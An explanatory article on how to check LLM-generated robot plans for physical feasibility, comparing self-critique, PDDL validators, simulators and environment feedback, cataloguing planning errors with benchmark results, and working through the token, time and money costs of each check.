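# Checking whether a language model's plan is physically feasible: self-critique, environment feedback and what each costs

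## How a language model plans for a robot, and where a check can be added

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Since about 2022, roboticists have used LLMs to turn an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the apple in the fridge", into a list of steps for a robot. The model and its prompt together form the planner. The model's training text covers kitchens in general, but the robot's kitchen may differ, so a plan that reads well can still be infeasible, meaning that it contains a step the robot cannot carry out or runs to the end without reaching the goal. Engineers can catch infeasible plans in several ways, which differ in whether they use requests to the model, simulator runs or the robot's own time.

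The language model usually plans the robot's steps without directly moving its joints. *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) splits the work between two levels. The language model writes a high-level plan, a list of subgoals that each pair an action with an object, using only eight actions: navigate, pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off and slice. A low-level planner then turns each subgoal into movements without needing the original instruction. *ABot-ER* (2026) summarises how other early systems produced their steps. SayCan combined the language model's knowledge with learned estimates of which skills were feasible, ProgPrompt had the model write the plan as a program, and Inner Monologue gave the model feedback from the environment so that the plan could change along the way.

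### The apple and the closed fridge

Suppose that the apple lies on the counter, the fridge is closed and the robot has one arm. The planner returns four steps:

1. Go to the counter.
2. Pick up the apple.
3. Go to the fridge.
4. Put the apple in the fridge.

The robot's skills carry out the first three without trouble. Step 4 fails because the door is shut.

The plan would still fail on this robot with "open the fridge" inserted before step 4, because the robot's only gripper is holding the apple. *Points2Plans* (2024) gives its language model the rule that a robot already holding an object cannot pick up, open or close another. The robot has to open the fridge before fetching the apple, or find somewhere to put the apple down. The added step would work on a robot with two arms. *UniPlan* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) records what each hand holds so that a planning program can work out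 which hand is free. The same steps can therefore be feasible for one robot and infeasible for another, and the instruction contains nothing to distinguish the two cases.

It also matters when the error is found. A checker that has the facts about the door and the gripper can reject the plan before the robot moves. If the robot finds the error by trying the plan, it has already carried out three steps of it and is standing at the fridge with its gripper full.

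### States, actions and preconditions

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the exact terms planning research uses for this. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, for example that the robot is at the counter, the gripper is empty and the fridge is closed. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

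In symbols, let *s* be the set of facts that are true now. The robot can carry out action *a* only if every fact in pre(*a*) belongs to *s*. The next state is then

*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old facts minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds. A plan solves the task if each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds in the last state.

The standard notation for such problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which dates from 1998. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, describe its two parts. A domain file lists the types of object, the possible facts about them and the available actions. A task file names the actual objects, the initial state and the goal. One household domain file can serve for the apple today and a plate tomorrow, with only the task file changing.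 Here is the action from step 4, simplified and modelled on the household domain of Guan and colleagues:

```
(:action put-in
  :parameters (?x - householdObject ?y - furnitureAppliance)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?y)
                     (robot-holding ?x)
                     (opened ?y))
  :effect (and (object-in ?x ?y)
               (robot-hand-empty)
               (not (robot-holding ?x))))
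```

To put an object *x* into an appliance *y*, the robot must be at *y* and holding *x*, and *y* must be open. Afterwards *x* is in *y*, the hand is empty and the robot no longer holds *x*. The question marks indicate variables, which the plan replaces with the apple and the fridge.

After step 3 of the kitchen plan, the state includes the facts that the robot is at the fridge and the apple is in its hand, but not that the fridge is open. The action is therefore impossible, because one of its three preconditions is missing. A short program can detect this without a robot by going through the plan step by step and comparing sets of facts.

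Such a program tests only what the domain file contains. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) describes a case where the pick-up action didn't mention doors. The robot failed to take a potato from a closed fridge, and a language model traced the failure to the incomplete PDDL and added the condition that anything openable must be open. But a language model can also write conditions incorrectly. In *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024), the model's prompt includes an example that turns the sentence "The fridge should be open" into a PDDL condition. When given the requirement that the target for pouring be a container, the model wrote a condition that the target be open.

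### Blocksworld

Much of the evidence about checking plans comes from Blocksworld, a simpler setting than a kitchen, where a robot hand must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another, or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on top. Like the kitchen plan, a plan that has the hand take a block from the bottom of a tower fails because it lacks an earlier step that would have made a precondition true.

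Blocksworld suits experiments because researchers can generate as many problems as they like, make them harder by adding blocks, and have a program judge every plan exactly. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) used 9,132 generated problems with 3 to 12 blocks, whose solutions ran from 3 to 39 actions. It calls Blocksworld a "canonical stress-test" on which standard language models fail reliably beyond a few blocks.

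That description no longer fits the strongest models. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 45 new Blocksworld tasks, with up to 477 blocks, and checked every answer with VAL, a standard plan validator. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 3, GPT-5 solved 21 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 35. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 29 with a half-hour limit per task. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, but its success rate over the whole series, which went up to 220 goal blocks, was about 58%.

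Earlier studies often used PlanBench, a test set whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. A 2023 finding that a model could not plan, or could not criticise a plan, may not apply to a model from 2026, so the model and date matter when interpreting any Blocksworld result.

The progress also carries over only partly to robots. A Blocksworld prompt gives every relevant fact and rule correctly, but a household robot has to find out for itself whether the fridge is closed. A model that is good at Blocksworld can still produce the four-step kitchen plan if its prompt leaves out the fridge door.

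### Open-loop and closed-loop planning

Whether the planner is told that the fridge door is closed depends on how the system is built. In open-loop planning, the planner writes the whole plan once and the robot executes it, with no feedback from the environment. In closed-loop planning, results return to the planner, which can then change the next steps. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) takes the term from control theory, where a closed-loop system adjusts itself using feedback from its own outputs. In the kitchen, a closed-loop system would send the planner a message that the fridge is closed and ask it to replan, which means writing a new plan or replacing the rest of the old one.

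*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the degrees in between with almost the same task, starting with the apple already in hand and the fridge closed. A reactive executor requests one action at a time from the model and includes the latest observation in each request. A batched executor requests several actions at once. This takes fewer requests, but the model writes the later actions before anyone knows how the earlier ones turned out.

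The same trade-off applies to a robot's movements. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) describes a robot controller that ran 64 predicted actions without correction and could not recover from a bad grasp. Replanning after every 8 actions kept the robot on course but required much more computation.

### Where a check can enter

A check can come before the robot moves or while it is moving. *Self-Corrective Task Planning by Inverse Prompting with Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three arrangements: the robot executes the plan unchecked, an external validator checks it first, or the language model checks it first. The other options are simulators, learned critics and feedback during execution.

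| Check | When | What supplies the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | Before execution | The language model judges the plan from its prompt and its training alone. |
| Validator | Before execution | A program compares each action's preconditions with a written model of the domain. |
| Simulator | Before execution | A simulation runs the action and reports the result, such as a collision. |
| Learned critic | Before execution | A network trained on past episodes scores how much the action helps to finish the task. |
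| Environment feedback | During execution | The world supplies an error message, a camera image or a failed grasp. |

A physics simulator and a validator with a PDDL file are both world models, since each predicts the next state from a state and an action. Guan and colleagues describe the PDDL version as a high-level simulator that takes little compute. The validator's result depends on the starting state it is given, so if the task file lists the fridge as open, the kitchen plan passes even if the real fridge is closed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes the related point that satisfying a specification does not make a robot safe.

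According to the same survey, a check before execution stops a bad plan and can also identify what the planner needs to repair. The wording of the feedback matters for repair, because "step 4 fails: the fridge is closed" gives the planner far more useful information than "invalid plan".

### Two meanings of "self-reflection"

Writers on this subject use "self-reflection" for two procedures that rely on different information. In one, more clearly called self-critique, a language model judges an untried plan without any outside signal. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, study the general case, where a model revises an answer using only its own capabilities, and call it intrinsic self-correction. They note that "self-correction" has no settled meaning either, and that the key distinction is where the feedback comes from.

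The other procedure, reflection on outcomes, starts after an attempt. When feedback from the environment shows that something went wrong, the model writes down why, so that the next attempt can go better. The best-known example is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). In its household experiments, which take place in a text game called ALFWorld, one version reflects when the agent has repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions. In another version, a language model decides whether the run failed, but it still reads the record of a real run, including the game's replies.

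On question answering, Reflexion gets even more help, because the environment's feedback includes whether each answer was correct. Huang and colleagues object to this use of correct answers, and the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) classifies Reflexion under "oracle information" for the same reason.

In the kitchen example, a model reflecting on the outcome has feedback that the fridge was closed, and only has to conclude that the robot should open it earlier. Criticising the plan before it is tried is harder because there is no such feedback. If the prompt does not mention the door, the model can at most point out that fridges are usually shut. Success at reflecting on outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a model can criticise untried plans. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) makes the general point that gains made with external feedback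 do not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

The confusion affects an influential complaint about cost in *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The paper divides earlier methods into "self-reflection", where language models evaluate plans, and "physical verification", where the environment supplies the feedback. It puts both Reflexion and ReAct, which alternates between reasoning, acting and observing, in the self-reflection group, although both depend on feedback from the environment.

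Zhang and colleagues argue that methods relying too much on self-critique or environment feedback suffer from "excessive and inefficient querying of LLMs". Their main example is RoCo, a system for teams of robot arms that gets feedback from the environment on each shared plan and queries the language models again if the plan fails. They propose a learned critic instead.

The complaint is about both too many requests to the language model and too many interactions with the environment, but a check can add one without the other. Self-critique adds requests to the model but no robot steps. A PDDL validator adds neither unless it finds a fault and the planner has to try again. The experiments also cover a particular setting, in which several agents work together and it is hard to tell how much any one action contributed to the result. ReAct, Reflexion and RoCo, three of the methods used for comparison,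 all draw on the environment, so comparing against them does not test self-critique in the strict sense. Whether checking a plan leads to excessive querying therefore has to be judged separately for each check, by how many requests it adds and how many failed attempts it prevents.

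## The errors planners make, and which check can see each one

A check can catch only the errors that its information reveals, so the number of failed attempts it prevents depends partly on which errors the planner makes. For example, a list of the kitchen's contents can show that a plan uses a dishwasher the kitchen doesn't have, but not that an apple is slippery.

Researchers often divide robot failures into planning failures and execution failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which labels recorded robot runs, classifies a run as a planning failure if the robot closes a cabinet too early and then tries to put an object in through the closed door. Missing a grasp or dropping the object is an execution failure. To choose a check, we need to divide planning failures further, because they can come from a wrong fact about the room, a forgotten step or a misread instruction, and detecting each one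 requires different information.

### Six causes of failure

Sometimes a plan relies on an object that is not there. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to put the knives in the dishwasher in a home without one. The planner may include a dishwasher in the plan anyway, and the robot may end up putting the knives in an empty cabinet. A program can catch this error by comparing the plan's objects with a list of what is in the room, as long as the list is right. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the robot remembers a jug on the dining table, but the jug is now in the fridge. A plan to fetch it from the table matches the robot's memory, so the error shows up only when the robot looks. A list can also leave out an object that is there. *Neurosymbolic Embodied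 Agents* (2026) describes a fork that blended into a tabletop, so the robot's vision system could miss it except at close range. If the fork is missing from the list, the check would reject a good plan to pick it up.

The error in the apple-and-fridge plan is an unmet precondition, which often results from steps in the wrong order. A validator can find this error before the robot moves. The environment exposes it when the step fails, but the feedback doesn't always explain the failure. *RPMS* (2026) stores lessons from failed actions in the text game ALFWorld. In one case, the robot tried to take a potato from a countertop, and the game returned only "Nothing happens." The stored lesson is that the robot must be at the right place and the container must be open, but the second condition doesn't apply to a countertop.

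Other plans call for an action the robot does not have. LLM-Planner had eight actions, and wiping a table was not among them. Comparing the plan with the robot's skill list catches this error, but it misses plans that use a listed skill for a purpose it cannot serve. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) assumed a robot with only a camera and a gripper and gave it requests such as judging whether an orange smells bad. In 188 responses, GPT-5.4 replaced the missing sense with a physical test, such as squeezing or lifting the object. Squeezing is on the skill list, so the plan would pass a simple lookup.

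Geometric failures include a target out of reach, a collision on the way and an object with no stable grasp. Common knowledge is enough to catch obvious cases, such as Yeke and colleagues' instruction to put a keyboard inside a cup. But whether a robot arm can move an apple past the milk to the back shelf depends on distances accurate to the centimetre, which are missing from both a prompt that describes the scene in words and an ordinary PDDL file. Checking this requires measured shapes and positions, which a physics simulator can use.

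A correct plan with sound geometry can still go wrong during execution. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave robots simulated kitchen tasks that required them to find information missing from the instruction. In one task, the robot tilted mugs to read the labels underneath, and the balls inside fell out and rolled onto the floor. A check before execution can estimate the risk of such an accident, but detecting one requires a camera or another sensor.

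The last error is a plan that runs perfectly but misses the goal. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave language models the task "serve a meal", and every model wrote the goal as chicken on the table instead of on a plate. A validator that receives this goal will approve a plan that leaves the chicken on the bare table. Detecting the error requires comparing the written goal or the final result with what the person asked for.

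| Cause | What exposes it | Checks that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | A complete and current list of objects, or a search | Validator or self-critique with the list; environment feedback once the robot looks |
| Unmet precondition or wrong order | The action rules and the current state | Validator or simulator; self-critique if the prompt contains the facts; environment feedback when the step fails |
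| Missing skill | The list of the robot's skills | Validator; self-critique with the list; environment feedback |
| Geometric failure | Measured shapes and positions, and the arm's dimensions | Simulator; self-critique for crude mismatches; environment feedback |
| Physical surprise | Sensor readings during the action | Environment feedback; a simulator can only estimate the risk |
| Missed goal | The meaning of the instruction and the final state | Self-critique that returns to the instruction; a validator only if its formal goal is right; environment feedback only if something tests the result |

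A learned critic can flag any kind of error that resembles failures in its training episodes if its input includes the relevant facts, so it has no fixed place in the table.

### What self-critique can test

Self-critique relies on the prompt and the model's general knowledge, which can be enough to catch an ordering mistake. If the prompt mentions the closed fridge and the single gripper, the model has the information it needs to find the error in the apple plan, though it may still overlook it.

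A locked drawer is different if the prompt doesn't mention the lock. Imagine two kitchens with identical prompts, where the drawer is locked in one and unlocked in the other. The critic receives the same text both times, so it has the same probability *q* of accepting a plan that opens the drawer. If a share *ℓ* of such drawers are locked, the critic's overall error rate is

*ℓq* + (1 − *ℓ*)(1 − *q*).

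The first term covers locked drawers where the critic accepts the plan, and the second covers unlocked drawers where it rejects the plan. For any *q*, the total is at least the smaller of *ℓ* and 1 − *ℓ*. If one drawer in five is locked, the critic does best by accepting every plan, which makes it wrong 20% of the time. A stronger model or a second round of criticism cannot reduce this error, but a photograph showing a keyhole could, because the two kitchens would then produce different prompts.

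A validator also can't detect that the drawer is locked if its task file leaves out the lock. Self-critique can still help without that fact, by flagging that the drawer is untested and adding a step to try it. The robot then gets the missing fact from the environment.

A puzzle in RoboQuest comes close to testing this directly. A chain of sliding bolts holds a lid shut, and some bolts block others. In one version the camera shows which bolt blocks which. In the other a cover hides the mechanism, so the robot has to pull bolts and watch what moves. GPT-6 Astra solved 94.4% of the open puzzles and 96.4% of the covered ones. It could make up for the missing information by experimenting, but its average number of decisions rose from 85 to 120. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94.4% to 36.8%. In 12 of 26 failed attempts it pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its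 plan, so feedback from the environment helps only if the planner uses it.

Environment feedback can miss errors that don't block an action. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran plans for 100 cooking tasks in a symbolic kitchen and separated immediate failures, where an unmet precondition blocks a step, from latent ones, where every step runs but the result is spoiled. Slicing raw chicken and then salad vegetables on the same unwashed board is a latent failure. GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.75 immediate and 1.11 latent failures. With feedback after every step, using the ReAct method, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent ones rose to 1.98. The simulated kitchen reported blocked actions but not contamination, and the actions added during replanning created more chances for contamination.

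One round of self-critique had nearly the opposite effect in the same kitchen, reducing latent failures to 0.40 per plan but immediate failures only to 1.22. The model learned in training that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board, which a robot's camera would not show. But Lu and colleagues gave the model a checklist that mentioned food and appliance safety, so the result doesn't show that it would have looked for these hazards unprompted. The benefit also depended on the model. With Llama 3.3 70B, total failures rose slightly, from 6.53 to 6.76 per plan.

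### HEAL: tasks that do not fit the scene

A planner can fail to use a fact that is in its prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by giving models a task description and a written list of the objects in the scene and their possible states. The models had to turn the task into a formal goal, such as "the book is on the shelf". Later parts of the system would use that goal for planning, so an object invented at this stage carries over into the plan.

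The researchers took tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and created mismatches in four ways:

- They added a non-existent object to the task, for example by asking the robot not to bump into a printer while shelving books.
- They removed a needed object from the scene, such as the books that the robot should put in a carton.
- They replaced names in the scene with synonyms, so that a task about a bucket came with a scene containing a pail.
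- They swapped the whole scene for an unrelated one, so that a robot told to shelve a book had only a scanner, a table and a floor.

This gave 2,574 prompts, on which they tested 12 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Gemini, Claude, Mistral and GPT families, including versions of Llama and Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The main measure was the percentage of objects mentioned in the answer that did not exist in the scene. These are some of the results for VirtualHome, the harder of the two simulators:

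| Model | Original task | Object added | Object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
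| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

Nearly every model had the most trouble with the unrelated scene, where the right answer was to produce no goal but most models tried to complete the task anyway. The errors in the other columns vary in seriousness. Writing "bucket" when the scene contains a pail would stop a program that matches names exactly, but a person would know what to fetch. Such substitutions account for the high figures for Claude and GPT-4o in the synonym column. A goal of not touching an absent printer is unlikely to make a robot do anything wrong.

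The researchers also asked three of the smaller models to revise their answers, and measured how often an object known to be absent still appeared in the output. In the unrelated scenes of VirtualHome, the rate started between 66% and 71%. General guidance reduced it to between 55% and 61%, and naming the invented objects reduced it to between 25% and 42%. Naming the objects requires something else to find them first. A program can do this because the object list is in the prompt, and it could reject the goal without asking the model to revise it.

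Such a program would still miss some bad answers. One model was asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that didn't have one, and it set the goal of turning on the shower. The shower exists and can be switched on, so the answer contains no hallucination, but it does not do what the person asked.

All the models in HEAL are now old. In 2026, Yeke and colleagues tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or query, for example because the object is missing or the action is impossible. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or queried 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, 16.5%. The average rate across the six models was 41.3% when the object was missing and 2.6% when several objects fitted the description.

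More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4, which declined less often at higher reasoning effort. HEAL hints at the same effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which invented 36.0% of its objects in unrelated scenes with thinking on and 18.4% with it off, although thinking did reduce its errors with added objects and synonyms. Extra reasoning may help a model match a task to a scene, but also help it justify attempting a task that cannot be done.

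Telling the models that they may decline, and showing them examples, had a much larger effect. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score rose from 18.2% to 93.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.6%. But every instruction in the test called for holding back, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Refusing feasible tasks is also an error, and is listed as one in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026). The test also penalised some plans to search for an object out of view, whereas Muriki and colleagues treat searching the likely places first as the right response. The low scores without the extra prompting therefore partly reflect a strict definition of when a robot should stop.

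### How often each error occurs

HEAL's rates come from prompts designed to cause mistakes. Benchmarks of ordinary household tasks give a better idea of the usual mix of errors, but they count them differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models in 2024. On 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, 53 of GPT-4o's plans ran to the end. A missing step stopped 36, a wrong order stopped 9, and invented objects or actions stopped only 1. A validator can find most of these errors. With OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 91 plans ran to the end and only 6 had a missing step. But 10 of the plans that ran missed the goal, slightly more than the 9 that failed to run. The improvement did not extend to VirtualHome, where o1-preview invented objects or actions in 11.5% of its plans, compared with 2.0% for GPT-4o.

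Robot-arm tasks produce a different mix of errors. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 110 of GPT-4o's failed runs. In household tasks, where the model chose among ready-made skills, missing steps caused 23% of the failures and invalid actions 22%. In another 13%, the model stopped because it wrongly concluded that it had finished. When it had to specify the arm's movements itself, inaccurate gripper positions caused 44% of the failures and perception errors 33%. *Robobench* (2025) attributed 25% of planning errors to violations of physical or spatial constraints.

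Muriki and colleagues provide more recent figures, from 1,350 simulated household runs with GPT-5.6 Luna under three planning methods. Using ReAct, the model attempted an action with an unmet precondition in 46.0% of runs, for example by trying to pick up an object before going to it. It used a non-existent object in only 0.2% of runs, although this excludes objects that it wrongly remembered. Inventing objects therefore seems to have become rare in ordinary tasks, but precondition errors are still common. Because ReAct can try again after a failed action, the researchers count precondition errors as wasted effort, separately from the causes of failure. The most common cause of failure was putting an object in the wrong place (29.3% of runs), followed by leaving out a required action (20.4%), and neither error necessarily triggers an error message.

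A second method in that study planned its steps with a PDDL planner. Precondition errors appeared in only 13.8% of its runs, but it completed 32% of the tasks, compared with ReAct's 45%. In some runs, the robot finished its list of actions with parts of the task still undone. The comparison shows that plans can pass a precondition check and still fail often, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because the methods differ in other ways.

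Better systems of this type still make the same sort of error. Every plan that *OntoPlan* (2026) returned ran without a precondition failure, yet the system failed 17 of 150 tasks, mainly because it chose the wrong object or place or left out part of the goal. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, errors in the robot's picture of the scene caused about 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks to fail. Only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the robot had a usable picture.

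We can learn little about geometric errors from these household figures. Muriki and colleagues gave the robot ready-made skills and did not separately count unreachable positions or impossible grasps. RoboQuest includes the physical movements and tests some of the strongest models of autumn 2026. Gemini 4 Argon did best, completing 23.8% of episodes, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Liu and colleagues traced the failures of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to their first uncorrected error. Failed movements accounted for 19–23% of these failures and accidental disturbances for 7–13%. In the largest group, 38–41%, the robot had never obtained the information it needed.

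The robot could often have obtained that information with one action. In 23–25% of all failures, a needed object stayed inside a drawer, box or other hiding place that the robot never opened, usually after the hiding place had appeared in its camera images at least five times. Self-critique could have shown that the robot had not looked inside, but not what was there.

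## What a query costs and how to count it

Opening a drawer to look inside takes a robot one action and a few seconds. Asking the language model to criticise the plan makes the robot wait and adds a request that costs money. To compare the two, we have to count actions, time and money separately, because a method that reduces one often increases another.

| Quantity | One unit | What the count leaves out |
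|---|---|---|
| LLM calls | One request to the language model | The length of the prompt and the reply |
| Tokens | A word or part of a word that the model reads (input) or writes (output) | The higher price of output tokens |
| World-model queries | One request to a simulator or validator for the result of an action | The computing needed, which is small for comparing facts and large for planning an arm movement |
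| Environment steps | One executed action | The size of the action, which could be a trip to the fridge or a small hand movement |
| Elapsed time | One second | Rare long waits, if only the average is given |
| Money | One dollar or cent | Robot time, if only the model's bill is counted |
| Irreversible damage | One event, such as a broken glass | How serious it was |

One step of a plan can involve several calls to the model. In *Generative AI in Embodied Systems*, Wan, Qian and colleagues (2025) timed 14 systems that use language models to control robots or simulated characters. One of them, CoELA, makes three calls per step, one to write a message to its partners, one to plan and one to select an action. Across the 14 systems, a step took 10 to 30 seconds on average and a whole task took 10 to 40 minutes.

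Elapsed time also depends on whether calls can run in parallel. *Bimanual Robot Manipulation via Multi-Agent In-Context Learning* (2026) tested ways of controlling a two-armed robot with GPT-5-mini. On a ball-lifting task, a single planner used about 7,100 tokens per attempt. A version in which two planners, one for each arm, exchanged messages used about 73,800 tokens and was less successful. It took a median of 278 seconds because later calls had to wait for earlier answers.

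Average times can hide the waits that cause trouble, so Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, report the 95th percentile, the time that only the slowest 5% of calls exceed. For a real robot arm picking up fruit, this was 29.4 seconds per replanning call before they shortened the prompts. Success rates can also hide delays. In one simulated task, the robots succeeded in all ten attempts even though every replanning call missed its deadline.

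### Why one count misleads

*Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on 600 Blocksworld problems, with at most 20 world-model queries per problem. ReAct chose one action at a time and kept the whole history in its prompt. Boomerang wrote a complete plan, tested it in the world model and, if it failed, wrote another with the error message added to the prompt. In the two versions of Tree of Interaction, a conventional search program tracked the possible states and used the language model to judge which actions and states looked promising, without showing it the history. The averages below are per problem, and the last column divides the total bill by the number of problems solved.

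| Method | LLM calls | Input tokens | World-model queries | Solved | Total bill | Bill per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 13.7 | 51,263 | 13.1 | 52% | $307.58 | $0.99 |
| Tree of Interaction, breadth-first | 39.6 | 32,163 | 18.0 | 29% | $192.98 | $1.11 |
| Tree of Interaction, depth-first | 28.3 | 23,454 | 16.9 | 37% | $140.72 | $0.63 |
| Boomerang | 5.7 | 38,236 | 12.2 | 78% | $229.41 | $0.49 |

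Boomerang made a fifth as many calls as the depth-first search but used 63% more tokens. The search cost less in total, but Boomerang solved more than twice as many problems, so it cost less per problem solved. All these methods cost far more than asking for a plan once without a world model, which came to $3.63 for the full set. With a reworded prompt, the single request even solved more problems than ReAct, but the researchers also relaxed the rules for picking up and putting down blocks, which makes the comparison less fair.

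The world model in that experiment was a fast symbolic program, so the number of queries hardly affected the running time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues were interested in the number because each query can be slow in robotics, where the world model may have to plan an arm movement and check it for collisions. They note that conventional planners that combine tasks with movements can take minutes on complex problems.

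A method can also use fewer tokens but require more robot movement. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of planning for simulated robots that lift boxes together. In the first, a single GPT-4 planner assigned all the actions. In the second, a separate language model for each robot checked its assigned action and could send the plan back with an objection. The checked version made about 15 times as many calls and used about 21 times as many tokens, but the unchecked planner needed 1.8 times as many steps to finish. If each step occupied several robots for a minute, the checks could be worth the extra calls, but a count of tokens alone would not show this.

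These averages cover only successful runs, which matters little here because both versions nearly always succeeded. In a harder box-moving task, the planner solved 32.5% of the problems when given its full dialogue history and 57.5% when given only past states and actions. The full-history version appeared to use fewer tokens, but its average probably came from easier problems. Cost figures should include failed runs because those cost money too.

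### How tokens add up over retries

A planner that receives feedback usually gets a longer prompt each time. Suppose that the first prompt has *b* tokens, covering the instruction, the robot's skills and the scene. Each round then adds *h* tokens of history, made up of the rejected plan and the feedback on it. The prompt in round *i* has *b* + (*i* − 1)*h* tokens, and the total input over *k* rounds is

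*b* + (*b* + *h*) + (*b* + 2*h*) + … + (*b* + (*k* − 1)*h*) = *kb* + *hk*(*k* − 1)/2.

With *b* = 1,000, *h* = 500 and *k* = 15, the base prompt accounts for 15,000 tokens and the repeated history for 52,500, for a total of 67,500. Fifteen independent retries, each starting from the original prompt, would use 15,000. Doubling the rounds to 30 while still repeating the history raises the total to 247,500, nearly four times as much. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that use tools, where the prompt grows linearly with the number of tool calls and the cumulative total grows quadratically.

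The model's replies add to this, and they cost more per token. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) lists GPT-5.2's January 2026 prices as $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 67,500 input tokens cost about 12 cents, and 15 replies of 300 tokens each add about 6 cents.

Independent retries save tokens, but the planner cannot learn from its earlier failures. In the box-lifting task, Chen and colleagues' checked version succeeded in every run when its prompts included past states and actions, and in none when they included no history. Leaving only the dialogue out of the prompts gave the best balance between success and token use.

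Another solution is to limit the history to the most recent rounds. *AIVV* (2026), a system that uses language models to check for faults in autonomous vehicles, keeps its prompts between about 1,200 and 2,000 tokens this way. In our example, keeping only the last two rounds would reduce the total to 28,500 tokens, and each further round would add 2,000. The planner could then repeat a mistake from three rounds ago, because that mistake would no longer be in its prompt.

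#### Several robots

Now suppose that *n* robots each add *h* tokens per round. If one central planner reads everything, the total input is

*kb* + *nhk*(*k* − 1)/2.

If every robot has its own planner and each planner reads everything, the whole expression is multiplied by *n*, so the history part grows with *n*². With four robots and the same numbers as before, a central planner reads 225,000 tokens, while separate planners read a total of 900,000. Wan and colleagues found that calls and tokens rose linearly with the number of agents under central planning and quadratically under decentralised planning.

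Real prompts can grow faster than this. In a simulated navigation task, Liu, You and colleagues measured 2,847 tokens per replanning call with one agent, 12,847 with four and 38,924 with eight. The average time per call rose from 2.3 to 9.9 and then 29.7 seconds. A call with eight agents used nearly 14 times as many tokens as a call with one, so either each agent was adding more text or the histories covered more rounds.

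#### Prompt caching

Prompt caching can make much of the repeated text cheap. The provider reuses its computation for the beginning of a prompt it has already processed, as long as the new prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that caching can reduce the price of reused input to about a tenth and the delay by up to 80%. For this input, Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal price for most models, a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1.

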